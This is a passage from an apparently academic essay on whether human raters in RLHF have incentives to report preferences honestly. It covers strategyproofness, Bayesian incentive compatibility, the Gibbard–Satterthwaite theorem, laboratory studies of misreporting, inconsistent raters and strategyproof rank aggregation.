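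Such a deal is fragile, because either partner would get 3 by voting honestly while the other kept to it. An organised campaign may still hold its members to the deal, particularly if they can show each other how they voted. Group strategyproofness, like ordinary strategyproofness, does not limit how many reports one side can submit.

### What counts as honest when labels are noisy

The definitions so far assume that each rater has only one honest report. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the same rater could honestly submit many different sets of labels. In the two-rater example, rater 1 prefers b but, when honest, picks it only about 56% of the time. Over ten comparisons, they have roughly a one-in-four chance of picking a more often than b.

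This is why Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty by the probabilities behind the labels. Under a strategyproof rule, a rater who draws labels using their real reward function gets at least as high an expected utility as they would using any false one, whatever data the others submit. This expectation averages only over the randomness in the rater's own labels, not over the other raters' preferences, so the condition is still a form of strategyproofness rather than BIC.

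Kleine Buening and colleagues could have defined honesty label by label, so that changing any label after drawing it would count as a lie, but they argue that this would blur the line between manipulating the model and correcting noise. Suppose rater 1 draws an unlucky set of labels in which a comes out ahead, and then switches a few labels to b. The new set represents the rater's preferences better and may also lead to a model the rater likes more. A rule that learns from labels could hardly avoid rewarding such corrections, so under this definition it would fail to be strategyproof for a reason that has little to do with deception.

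Their choice restricts the lies they consider to those that look like the noisy answers of a rater with some other reward function of the assumed form. A rater who decides on each label separately may produce a pattern that no such function would generate, and the guarantee does not directly cover that pattern.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each participant reports a complete set of preferences and that the developer reads it without error. Honesty then simply means reporting one's true preferences, and any remaining randomness comes from the rule itself. A proof of strategyproofness under these assumptions does not automatically apply to a system that estimates preferences from a few hundred clicks, because estimation errors can bring back an incentive to lie.

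## What each notion assumes about the rule and about the people

Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) places fewer conditions on the rule than strategyproofness does, but it assumes more about the raters. It works only if they hold the right beliefs about one another, whereas under strategyproofness those beliefs make no difference. Economists usually present BIC as a weakening of strategyproofness, as Dasgupta and Mishra do with the ordinal version of BIC, but that description fits only the conditions on the rule.

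### Fewer conditions on the rule, more on the raters

Suppose three raters each rank three responses, and a rater's ranking fixes their utilities, so each rater has six possible types. A rater can have one ranking and report another in 6 × 5 = 30 ways. BIC imposes one inequality per rater for each of these. Strategyproofness imposes one for each combination of a misreport and one of the 36 pairs of rankings the other two raters might report, which makes 1,080 per rater. With 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, BIC still imposes 30 inequalities per rater, while strategyproofness imposes more than 10³¹.

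Each BIC inequality is a weighted average of the matching strategyproofness inequalities, so a rater's losses from lying in some cases can offset the gains in others. A plurality vote can therefore make honesty optimal on average for every ranking, even though a rater who knew the other votes would sometimes lie. Strategyproofness doesn't allow this offsetting, so a designer who insists on it often has to narrow the problem, for example by offering only two responses or by assuming that raters' preferences have a particular shape.

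BIC gets its slack from assumptions about people:

| | Strategyproofness | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities for each of three raters | 1,080 | 30 |
| What raters must believe about others' preferences | Nothing | The probabilities that the designer assumed |
| What raters must believe about others' reports | Nothing | That they are honest |
| What the designer must know | Which preferences are possible | Which are possible, and how likely raters think each one is |

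Both notions also assume that raters know what they want, care about the trained model rather than the act of reporting, and realise that honesty is their best choice. Raters can realise this more easily under strategyproofness, because they don't have to estimate any probabilities, but they may still not realise it.

### Truth under every prior

A rule is strategyproof exactly when it is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) under every possible prior, so the two notions coincide if the designer does not rely on any particular beliefs. The economist John Ledyard explored this link in the late 1970s.

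If a rule is strategyproof, no lie ever helps, so no lie can help on average, and honest reporting is an equilibrium under every prior. If a rule is not strategyproof, some lie gains an amount g against one particular set of reports, R*. Let L be the most that the same lie can lose against any other reports, and choose a prior under which the others' true types are R* with probability p. If the others are honest, the lie gains at least pg − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive whenever p is greater than L/(g + L), so honest reporting is not an equilibrium under that prior. In the plurality vote, a rater who valued their second choice at 0.9 could gain 0.27 by lying in one case and lose at most 0.37 in any other, so a 58% chance of the first case is enough to make lying worthwhile.

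This argument works only if the designer considers a wide range of priors. Dasgupta and Mishra specify that the range must include priors under which raters' types are correlated or different raters have different odds. For instance, if R* consists of one rater who favours B and one who favours C, no prior that draws both raters' types independently with the same odds can make R* more than 50% likely.

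*Robust Mechanism Design* extends the question to beliefs about other people's beliefs, which a rule might also ask people to report. The equivalence still holds if the designer has settled on a single outcome for each combination of preferences. A rule that achieves those outcomes whatever people believe must satisfy the ex post condition, which is the same as strategyproofness when values are private. The equivalence also holds if utility is linear in money and the designer can set payments freely. But it can fail if payments have to balance, or if the designer would accept any of several outcomes. Then a rule can sometimes use the reported beliefs to choose among acceptable outcomes and make truthful reporting an equilibrium whatever people believe, even though no strategyproof rule always produces an acceptable outcome. A company that would accept any of several trained models might be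 in this position.

### Wilson's argument for ignoring beliefs

The economist Robert Wilson gave an influential reason for wanting rules that do not depend on anyone's guess about beliefs. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from a passage he published in 1987. Wilson accepted that traders may have common knowledge of the trading rules, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. He objected to models that also assume common knowledge of one trader's probabilities for another's preferences, and he expected game theory to advance by "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge".

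In practice, a rule tuned to one set of beliefs may fail under another. Bergemann and Morris observe that mechanisms that are optimal in theory are often too sensitive to details the designer does not have. In their example from auction theory, a seller who knows the prior can, under standard assumptions, take the entire gain from trade. Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that this result breaks down unless each bidder's beliefs about the others reveal how much that bidder values the object. That condition fails if two people have the same expectations about their rivals but value the object differently, which is not unusual.

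One objection to ignoring beliefs is that it discards useful information. A developer who has surveyed people on similar questions knows roughly how their preferences are distributed, and a rule that used this knowledge might produce a better model.

Dasgupta and Mishra's work on assigning objects to people shows how much such knowledge can help. Under a rule called probabilistic serial, everyone "eats" their favourite available object at the same speed, and the share a person eats of an object is their probability of receiving it. The rule treats people with the same ranking equally. It is also ordinally efficient, meaning that, judged by rankings alone, no other set of lotteries is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. With four or more people, no strategyproof rule has both properties. Probabilistic serial has both, though people can sometimes gain by lying. In one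 example with three people, someone who ranks the objects c, a, b can cut their chance of getting b from 1/3 to 1/4 by claiming to like a best. But if all rankings are equally likely, the rule is ordinally BIC, so nobody who expects the others to be honest has a reason to lie.

In the same paper, Dasgupta and Mishra prove that a rule must be strategyproof if it stays ordinally BIC when the odds change slightly, with everyone's preferences still drawn independently from the same distribution. The result requires that moving an object up one place in your ranking never reduces your chance of getting it. For such rules, a designer who is even slightly unsure of the odds therefore gains nothing by requiring only ordinal BIC instead of strategyproofness.

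This collapse happens largely because the ordinal version of BIC has to cover people who are almost indifferent between two options, and a tiny change in the odds can lead them to lie. If the designer also knows that preferences are reasonably strong, there is some margin for error. In the plurality vote with equal odds, a rater who valued their second choice at 0.9 gained about 0.04 more from honesty than from lying, and a small mistake about the odds would not reverse that. The case for using beliefs is therefore better when the developer has evidence on how strongly raters feel, which pairwise comparisons alone do not provide.

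### The revelation principle and untruthful equilibria

The revelation principle holds separately for each notion. If people have dominant strategies under some rule, a strategyproof rule that asks for their types directly can produce the same outcomes. If a rule instead has an equilibrium under a given prior, a direct rule that is BIC under that prior can produce the equilibrium outcomes. To find out whether any rule can achieve a goal, a theorist therefore only needs to check rules that ask for types and make honesty optimal.

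In both versions the developer builds the direct rule by playing the raters' strategies for them, but the equilibrium version requires the developer to know much more. Suppose that supporters of an unpopular response vote tactically if they like their second choice enough. The direct rule asks each rater how much they like each response and casts the tactical vote for them, which requires the developer to know how popular each response is. If the unpopular response gains support and the developer doesn't notice, the rule will keep casting tactical votes that no longer help, and some raters will do better by misstating their preferences. With a dominant strategy, a rater's best vote doesn't depend on how popular each response is, so the developer doesn't need to know this.

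The principle also guarantees only that truth-telling is one of the equilibria. Suppose three raters vote between A, B and C, all six rankings are equally likely, and everyone values their second choice at 0.9. Honest voting is one equilibrium. In another, A's supporters all vote for their second choice, so each vote is equally likely to go to B or C. A rater who ranks A first and B second then expects a utility of 0.54 from voting for A and 0.675 from voting for B, so voting for B is better. Supporters of B and C still do best to vote for their favourites. In this equilibrium, A loses even when all three raters like it best. By symmetry, there are two more equilibria, one in which B's supporters vote for their second choice and one in which C's do.

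The rule and the preferences are the same in all four cases. The equilibrium depends on what raters expect of one another, and an opinion poll or a rumour could change those expectations. Schemes that pay raters for agreeing have a similar problem, because everyone may settle on the same uninformative answer.

Strategyproof rules can have untruthful equilibria too, for example when three raters who prefer x to y all vote for y. This equilibrium is much less of a threat, because each rater loses nothing by switching to an honest vote and gains if there is any chance that the other two votes will split. But in the three-way vote, a supporter of A who stays honest after A's other supporters have switched is worse off for it.

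If honesty is strictly better than every lie, whatever the others report, there are no untruthful equilibria. Bergemann and Morris extend this reasoning to people whose preferences depend on what others know. They repeatedly eliminate reports that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and find conditions under which only the intended outcomes remain. Roughly, each person's preferences must not depend too strongly on the others' information. Voting rules usually don't make honesty strictly better, because a single vote often doesn't change the outcome.

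### What raters know about one another

A contractor who compares chatbot responses at home may never meet another rater or know how the company combines the labels. Not knowing these things can discourage lying when the benefit of a lie depends on what other raters want. For example, the rater who pretended to dislike warmth gained because the other rater cared about warmth to just the right degree, and a rater who didn't know this might end up worse off by lying.

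But some lies, such as the small shift of reward that Sun and colleagues found, work whatever the others report, so a group could use them without knowing anything about the other groups. To be prevented from lying, the group would also have to be ignorant of the rule, and exaggerating its likes and dislikes is an easy strategy to think of.

Raters' ignorance of each other also doesn't guarantee that the conditions for BIC hold. BIC compares averages, and a proof of it calculates them from one particular set of probabilities, often equal odds for every ranking. A rater who knows nothing about the others may not hold those probabilities. Suppose two raters have identical preferences and both like A best. One spends time among people who agree and thinks A has a third of the support, while the other feels like an outsider and puts it at 10%. In the plurality vote, the first should be honest,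 but the second may do better to lie. If both are guessing, they share no prior, and the designer's proof applies to each of them only if their guess falls where the proof holds.

Strategyproofness removes the need for beliefs about other people, but raters who don't know the rule may still misreport. Suppose five users rate how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. One wants a 6, expects the other four to average 5, and assumes that the company will take the mean. To bring the mean up to 6, this user has to report 10. If the company actually uses a strategyproof rule, reporting 10 gains the user nothing over reporting 6, but the user will report 10 anyway. A strategyproof rule therefore depends on raters understanding it or trusting the company when it says that honesty is best.

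### Whether people are honest when honesty is best

Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories for decades. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding your true value is a dominant strategy because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. Yet laboratory bidders tend to bid more than their true value. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, cites this finding from 1987 as an example of people missing a dominant strategy.

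Shengwu Li proposed an explanation that Zhang calls the most influential in this field. To see that honesty is best in a second-price auction, a bidder has to compare bids case by case, according to what the others might do. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where the player could depart from it, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. The player then doesn't need to compare case by case. An ascending auction meets this condition. The price rises on a clock and each bidder decides when to leave. Someone who stays beyond their value can only break even or lose money, while leaving costs nothing. The sealed-bid version fails because the worst outcome of an honest bid is winning nothing, while the best outcome of an excessive bid is winning at a very low price. A rule that gives every type an obviously dominant strategy is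 obviously strategyproof.

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Some groups played ten rounds of the sealed-bid second-price auction and others played ten of the ascending version. If everyone had played their dominant strategy, the two formats would have produced the same prices. The price came within $2 of that prediction 31 percentage points more often in the ascending auction. In the first five rounds, the price differed from the prediction by an average of $8.04 in the sealed-bid auction and $3.19 in the ascending auction. Sealed bidders improved with practice, but the average error in their last five rounds was still $4.99, more than the roughly $4 profit a winner could expect.

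The same students also chose among four cash prizes, whose values everyone could see. In one version, each student submitted a ranked list, and a computer went through the students in order of priority, giving each the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other version, students took turns picking a prize. Both versions are strategyproof, but only picking in turn is obviously strategyproof. With lists, 36% of games ended with a wrong allocation, compared with 7% when students picked in turn. When Li ran a single round with 404 new participants and prizes worth up to $15, the error rates were 40% and 8%. A third of the submitted lists were wrong, and the most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first.

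This last result is directly relevant to raters. A third of the participants misreported their preferences under a strategyproof rule, even though those preferences were clear (everybody prefers $15 to $12) and the task took only a few minutes to learn.

Obvious strategyproofness may not be the right remedy. Even a majority vote between two responses fails Li's test, because a voter's favourite can lose after an honest vote and can still win after a dishonest one. Yet few people would find that choice difficult. Zhang gives a similar example, in which two players each pick a number and receive it plus a large multiple of the other's number. Picking the highest number is clearly best, but it is not obviously dominant, because the other player's choice affects the payoff much more.

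Zhang suggests that people also find a dominant strategy by comparing similar options. Suppose an object is worth $3.50 to you, bids are in whole dollars, and a tie for the highest bid means no sale. You have to consider three possible rival bids to see that bidding $4 is better than bidding $7, but only one to see that it is better than bidding $5. In an ascending auction, bidders make such small comparisons as they go, because at each price they decide whether to stay in a little longer.

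A later experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), which Zhang discusses, helps separate the two explanations. In one version, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This format is not obviously strategyproof, yet it removed about half the difference in errors between the sealed and ascending formats. Letting people decide as the clock ran removed a further 12%, which was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals leave accounted for most of the rest. Zhang takes this as evidence for the small comparisons, though bidders may also have learnt from watching the clock. If Zhang is right, a developer could make a strategyproof rule easier to follow just by presenting it better.

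People also misreport when much more is at stake. The match that assigns new US doctors to hospitals uses a version of deferred acceptance, under which applicants should rank hospitals honestly. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) discusses evidence that 17% of surveyed participants had misreported their preferences, and that 23% did so in an experiment. Applicants' true preferences are normally hidden, but they would presumably prefer a place with a scholarship to the same place without one. In another matching market, some applicants ranked the place without the scholarship higher. Some of them may have misunderstood the rule and feared that asking for money would hurt their chances.

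### When explaining the incentives makes people less honest

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether telling people about the incentives makes them more honest. Students at the University of Pittsburgh were told the probability that a computer had chosen a red urn rather than a blue one, then had to report it. A report of q gave them a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. The overall chance of winning is highest when q is the true probability. With a true probability of 0.8, an honest report wins 84% of the time, a report of 0.7 wins 83% and a report of 0.6 wins 80%.

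All participants were told that honest reporting would give them the best chance of the prize. One group of about 60 also saw the exact chances of winning for each report they considered, while another group of the same size did not. In the first group, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in the second. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. The first group also tended to move their answers towards 50%. One participant explained that "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways" by answering 50%, whichever urn the computer had chosen. That is correct, but answering 50% gives a lower overall chance of winning than honest reporting. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the same data and confirmed the bias towards 50%.

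A third group had a calculator that computed the overall chance of winning for any report. This brought false reports down to 39.8% when the true probability was not 50%, still nearly twice the rate of the group that saw no numbers. From these comparisons, Danz and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the informed group's false reports came from failing to combine the two chances correctly and 37% from some other feature of the incentives. The rest would probably have occurred without the numbers.

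In this experiment, then, people reported more honestly when they didn't know the numbers. But a fourth group started without the numbers and saw their chances of winning after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Raters or users might change in a similar way if they could see how their answers affected a model or their pay.

The comparison with RLHF is limited because the students had no stake in anyone else's outcome and their reports were not combined with other people's. The penalty for a small lie was also tiny, so they had little reason to work out the best answer. But the results suggest a test. A developer could explain the aggregation rule in detail to a random half of the raters and check whether their labels differ from those of the other half. If the explanation makes answers less honest, a proof that honesty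 is optimal will not be much help.

Danz and colleagues are uneasy about withholding the details, since incentives are supposed to push people towards the truth. A fifth group received a short verbal description of how the computer awarded the prize, without worked numbers, and 24.5% of its reports were false, which seems to leave some room for openness. A company with a strategyproof rule can also truthfully tell raters that honesty is in their interest, whatever they believe about one another. If the rule is only BIC, the same advice is sound only if the raters' beliefs are right and the others follow it too.

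### Raters who have no settled preference

Every condition so far compares a rater's report with the rater's true type. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) objects that many raters may not have a true type. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. Psychologists have found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard RLHF also assumes a stable underlying preference.

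Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings in which one person had judged the same or similar material twice. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

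They then classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 32% to be constructed preferences, where the rater could reasonably look at the response in more than one way. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

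Some of the headline figures probably overstate the problem. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, but the overall rate of 20% implies that raters with many pairs were far more consistent. In PluriHarms, 36% of pairs differed by at least 15 points, but four of the seven prompt pairs made requests that differed in harmfulness, so raters had good reason to score them differently. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points, which is still a lot for a dataset about safety.

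The errors may not cancel out either. The more consistent half of raters scored the PluriHarms prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be an artefact of the scale, since a person who gives nearly everything a 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

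They accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another, and that a constructed preference carries some information, for example if someone would choose the same response in 75% of contexts. They also consider whether the raters were simply careless, but report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

The theory of incentives applies unchanged to raters with settled views. A rater with no preference finds every outcome equally good, so honesty is trivially optimal and the report contains nothing worth collecting. Constructed preferences are harder to deal with. The person who scored the Kanye answer 87 and then 54 may have been sincere both times. A strategyproof rule would give them no reason to misreport the preference they held when they answered, but they might hold a different one by the time they use the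 model.

Undecided raters also make it easier for a determined minority to get its way. Suppose ten of 100 raters agree to vote for y whatever they think. If the other 90 prefer x by 60% to 40%, x wins by 54 votes to 46. If the 90 have no view and toss coins, the expected vote is 55 to 45 for y.

Consistency checks would not catch a minority of raters who are trying to steer the model. A rater who follows a plan will give the same answer every time a question is repeated, and probably also when it is reworded. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore increase that minority's share of the feedback.

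## Why truth can rarely be a dominant strategy without payments

Suppose that raters know what they want and report it honestly whenever honesty is their best choice. The developer then only needs a strategyproof rule, meaning one that makes honesty each rater's best choice whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that few such rules exist. If raters may have any preferences, and the rule picks one of three or more possible outcomes without using chance or payments, it is strategyproof only if it always picks the same rater's favorite outcome.

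### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns rules that take a ranking of the possible responses from each rater and choose one response. It has three conditions:

- The rule is deterministic, so the same rankings always produce the same response.
- At least three responses are attainable, meaning that each of them wins for some combination of rankings.
- Each rater may have any ranking of the responses, without ties.

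A strategyproof rule that meets these conditions is dictatorial: one fixed rater always gets their favourite attainable response.

Dropping any one of the conditions makes other rules possible. A majority vote between two responses is strategyproof, and so is picking a rater at random and following their ranking. If the responses run from formal to casual and every rater prefers those closer to their own ideal, choosing the median of the raters' ideals is also strategyproof.

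Asking raters for scores or comparisons instead of rankings doesn't avoid the theorem. By the revelation principle, any rule that uses scores or comparisons and gives raters dominant strategies is equivalent to a strategyproof rule based on rankings, to which the theorem applies.

### A proof for two raters and three responses

The menu test makes the proof fairly short. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest rater always gets the response they rank highest on the menu that the other rater's report leaves them. ABC denotes the ranking that puts A first, B second and C third.

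If both raters rank the same response first, it wins. For any attainable response A, some pair of rankings makes A win. If rater 1 switches to any ranking with A on top, A still wins, because it was already on their menu. If rater 2 then does the same, A wins again for the same reason. So rater 2's favourite is always on rater 1's menu, since rater 1 can make it win by ranking it first too.

Now let rater 2 report ABC. Rater 1's menu contains A, and it may also contain B, C or both.

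It can't be just A and C, because then a rater 1 with the ranking BCA would get C, rater 2's last choice. Rater 2 could then make B win by falsely reporting BCA too.

It can't be just A and B either, although this takes a few more steps:

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | ABC | B | B is rater 1's favourite from the menu of A and B |
| CAB | ABC | A | A is rater 1's favourite from the same menu |
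| CBA | CBA | C | Both rank C first |
| CBA | ACB | C | Rater 2's menu contains B and C but not A |
| CAB | ACB | C | The fourth row puts C on rater 1's menu |

In the fourth row, B and C are on rater 2's menu because of the first and third rows. A is not on the menu, because rater 2 would otherwise have got it in the first row. The second and fifth rows show that the rule is not strategyproof, since a rater 2 whose real ranking is ACB gets C by being honest but would get A by reporting ABC.

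The letters are interchangeable, so whatever rater 2 reports, rater 1's menu contains either all three responses or only rater 2's favourite. We still need to show that the same case holds for every report. Suppose rater 2 reports ABC and this leaves rater 1 the full menu. If rater 1 wants C, then C wins, which is rater 2's worst result under that ranking. Rater 2 would gain from any report that cut the menu to A or B alone, so every report that cuts the menu must have C on top. ACB has A on top, so it also leaves the full menu. The same reasoning applied to ACB shows that every report that cuts the menu must have B on top. No ranking has both B and C on top, so no report cuts the menu.

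Either rater 1 can always choose from all three responses and is the dictator, or rater 1 can only get rater 2's favourite and rater 2 is the dictator. The full theorem extends this to any number of raters and more than three responses.

### Rules that use chance

Gibbard later extended the result to rules that produce lotteries over outcomes. He showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of unilateral rules, in which one rater alone determines the lottery, and duple rules, which confine the outcome to two fixed responses. The odds in the mixture don't depend on anyone's report. For example, a developer could toss a coin, then follow a randomly drawn rater on heads and hold a majority vote between responses A and B on tails.

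Wojtowicz and colleagues found pooled RLHF to be strategyproof in the limiting case. This is consistent with the theorem, since pooled RLHF in that case amounts, on average, to drawing a rater at random for each question. They also prove that the distance from that case shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive.

A unilateral rule doesn't have to choose its rater's favourite response. It could toss a coin between the rater's top two, and honesty would still be the rater's best strategy. Dictatorial rules are therefore only one kind of unilateral rule, a distinction that is sometimes lost in papers on RLHF. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the lottery theorem as allowing mixtures of duples and dictatorial rules, and they borrow the term "duple" when stating the deterministic theorem. This matters for one of their proofs.

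### Demonstrations that have consequences

Fickinger and colleagues applied the lottery theorem to a system that learns from one demonstration by each of several people and then acts for all of them. Their model allows only finitely many courses of action, so the theorem implies that if everyone has a dominant way to demonstrate, the system must use a mixture of rules that one person controls and rules confined to two courses of action.

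Fickinger and colleagues doubt that restricting people's preferences would be realistic, since real tasks can reward many different patterns of behaviour, and they leave payments out of their model. They also show that people can compute their best lie quickly. Their solution is to collect demonstrations whose outcomes affect the demonstrator. For example, someone who drives a bad route to mislead a navigation system will also arrive late.

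In their model, a person's payoff is

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the system then does),

where β measures how much the demonstration itself matters compared with the system's behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M, honesty is best under every rule. In a one-step task, this is because a misleading action costs the demonstrator at least β, while the system's response can be worth at most M. If rewards can be fractions, β must exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best action and their next best. With rewards of up to 10 and a gap of 0.5, one demonstration would have to matter more than 20 times as much as everything the system does afterwards. That seems unlikely for a system that will repeat the task for years.

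Smaller consequences still remove some incentives to lie. Consider a plurality vote with three voters, three options and ties broken by lot, and suppose each voter's utilities add up to 1. When votes have no direct consequences, a voter can sometimes gain by lying under a third of all possible sets of utilities. When β is 1, this falls to a ninth. For example, a voter who values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1 no longer gains by lying. If the others are split between B and C, switching from A to B raises this voter's expected utility from the winner from 0.33 to 0.4, but it lowers the utility they get directly from the option they vote for by 0.1, which outweighs the gain.

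Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay, the Twitter chatbot that pranksters corrupted, would have been safe if it had learnt from people's work accounts, where offensive messages would have had consequences for the people who sent them. Paid raters who compare two chatbot answers rarely face such consequences. A programmer who accepts suggested code and then has to use it has more reason to give honest feedback.

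Honest demonstrations also leave out compromises. Suppose two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Each demonstrates their favourite, which is worth 0.6 to the two of them combined, although the middle action is worth 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a system that works with one person at a time and carries out the action they pick only if they haven't picked it before. People who prefer earlier rewards will then pick actions in order of preference, so the system learns their second and third choices. The best possible total value can still exceed the system's expected total by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions.

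### What strategyproofness costs in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorems to work out how much social welfare must be lost to make RLHF strategyproof. They show that such a method could be used to run an election, so the limits on voting rules also apply to it.

Any election with k voters can be recast as a training problem with k raters and a single prompt. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so a rater's weights are their rewards. Each rater's favourite has a reward of 1, their second choice has a reward just below 1, and the rest have rewards close to 0, in the order of the rater's ranking. A strategyproof training method applied to these raters would be a strategyproof voting rule. If it is deterministic, it must either always follow the same rater or only ever select from two responses.

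Suppose it follows the first of four raters:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | just below 1 |
| Raters 2, 3 and 4 | 0 each | 1 each |
| **Average** | **1/4** | **almost 1** |

Because rater 1 very slightly prefers A, the method picks it and loses almost 3/4 of the achievable average reward. With k raters, the fraction lost approaches (k − 1)/k, so the ratio of actual to best possible welfare approaches 1/k. A method that can only choose between two responses does even worse if every rater finds both worthless and loves a third.

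The worst-case loss of any strategyproof method is therefore at least (k − 1)/k, and its worst-case welfare ratio is at most 1/k. For 40 raters, as in the InstructGPT project, the ratio is at most 2.5%. More data can't raise this limit, because it holds even when the developer knows everyone's reported preferences exactly. If every rater's rewards run from 0 to 1, following a single rater also guarantees at least 1/k of the best possible total, because that rater always gets a reward of 1 and the best total is at most k.

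Lotteries also matter in practice. Raters' labels are partly random, so with limited data even a deterministic training method can produce different models from the same preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which each rater has a private favourite that is nearly worthless to the others, and everyone's second choice is the same compromise. The compromise is worth almost k in total across the k raters, while each private favourite is worth only about 1. A rule that picks a rater at random and follows their preference never chooses the compromise. A duple rule could choose it, but each duple rule considers only two responses and there are many possible compromises, so at least one compromise has very little chance of winning.

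This argument does not cover the other unilateral rules. If the developer draws a rater and tosses a coin between their top two responses, the compromise wins half the time. With 40 raters, the expected total is then about 51% of the best possible, instead of 2.5%. This rule fails in a different worst case, where each rater has two private favourites and ranks the compromise third. A rule that randomises over the drawn rater's top ten would similarly fail if each rater had ten private favourites. The 1/k bound for lotteries therefore probably holds if there are enough responses, but the proof needs this extra step.

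The March 2025 abstract presented the k-fold loss without qualification, but the final version, published at NeurIPS, limits it to "the worst case". The qualification matters because a dictatorial rule loses nothing when everyone has the same favourite.

### Asking for a whole ranking

Choosing a single winner leaves little room for compromise, so one might hope that a rule that ranks all the responses could be strategyproof. A ranking would suit RLHF, because a reward model's scores already rank the responses to a prompt.

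The developer can't simply hold a majority vote on each pair of responses. Each vote would be strategyproof on its own, but the results may contradict one another, as in the election where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes the same problem for other linked questions, such as a panel's estimates of productivity, employment and GDP.

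Whether a lie helps also depends on how raters compare whole rankings. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that each rater wants the final ranking to be as close as possible to their own in Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of responses that two rankings put in opposite orders. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings. This rule is strategyproof for up to three responses, given suitable tie-breaking.

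With four responses it no longer is. In Lederer's example, five raters have the rankings ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. The fourth rater can gain by reporting CBDA instead of BCDA:

| Possible result | Total distance if all are honest | Total distance after the lie | Distance from the fourth rater's real ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DABC | 13 | 14 | 4 |
| CDAB | 14 | 13 | 3 |

Honest reports produce DABC, and the lie produces CDAB, which is one pair closer to what the fourth rater wants.

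Lederer proves that no rule, including the Kemeny rule, can be strategyproof in this sense while being both anonymous (it treats all raters alike) and unanimous (it puts x above y whenever every rater does). The theorem covers five or more responses with any even number of raters, and four responses with a number of raters divisible by four. The question is open for odd numbers of raters, and the answer may differ there, since rules with all three properties exist for four responses and three or five raters.

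The proof began with a computer search. Even two raters and five responses allow 14,400 combinations of rankings, and a rule has to choose one of 120 results for each. The three requirements were written as a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. The solver found no rule that meets all three requirements for two raters and five responses, or for four raters and four responses, and Lederer extends these cases to larger numbers by induction. A human-readable version of the proof covers about 200 combinations of rankings and takes more than 20 pages. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole theorem from its starting assumptions.

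Lederer also proves by hand that no strategyproof rule always follows the majority on every pair when the majority's choices form a consistent ranking. This proof applies when there are at least four responses and the number of raters is either odd and at least nine, or even and at least 18. A computer proof for exactly four responses lowers the minimum to three raters.

These results are slightly less restrictive than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Some strategyproof and unanimous rules for rankings are not dictatorial, although they treat raters unequally. The Kemeny rule also satisfies a weaker condition called betweenness strategyproofness. Roughly, a rater can't gain agreement with their own ranking on some pairs by misreporting without losing it on others. In the example, the fourth rater gains agreement on two pairs (C over D and C over A) but loses it on B over C. A rater who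 cares mainly about B over C would be better off reporting honestly.

Since some lie will always work, Lederer measures how much a rater can gain by lying. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can increase the number of pairs on which the result agrees with the rater. In the example, lying raises that number from two to three, a ratio of 1.5. For nine responses, the most that OpenAI's raters ranked at a time for InstructGPT, the Kemeny rule has an incentive ratio between 27 and 36. The ratio has no upper limit for the Borda count and similar scoring rules, because a rater who would get no agreeing pairs by being honest can still get some by lying.

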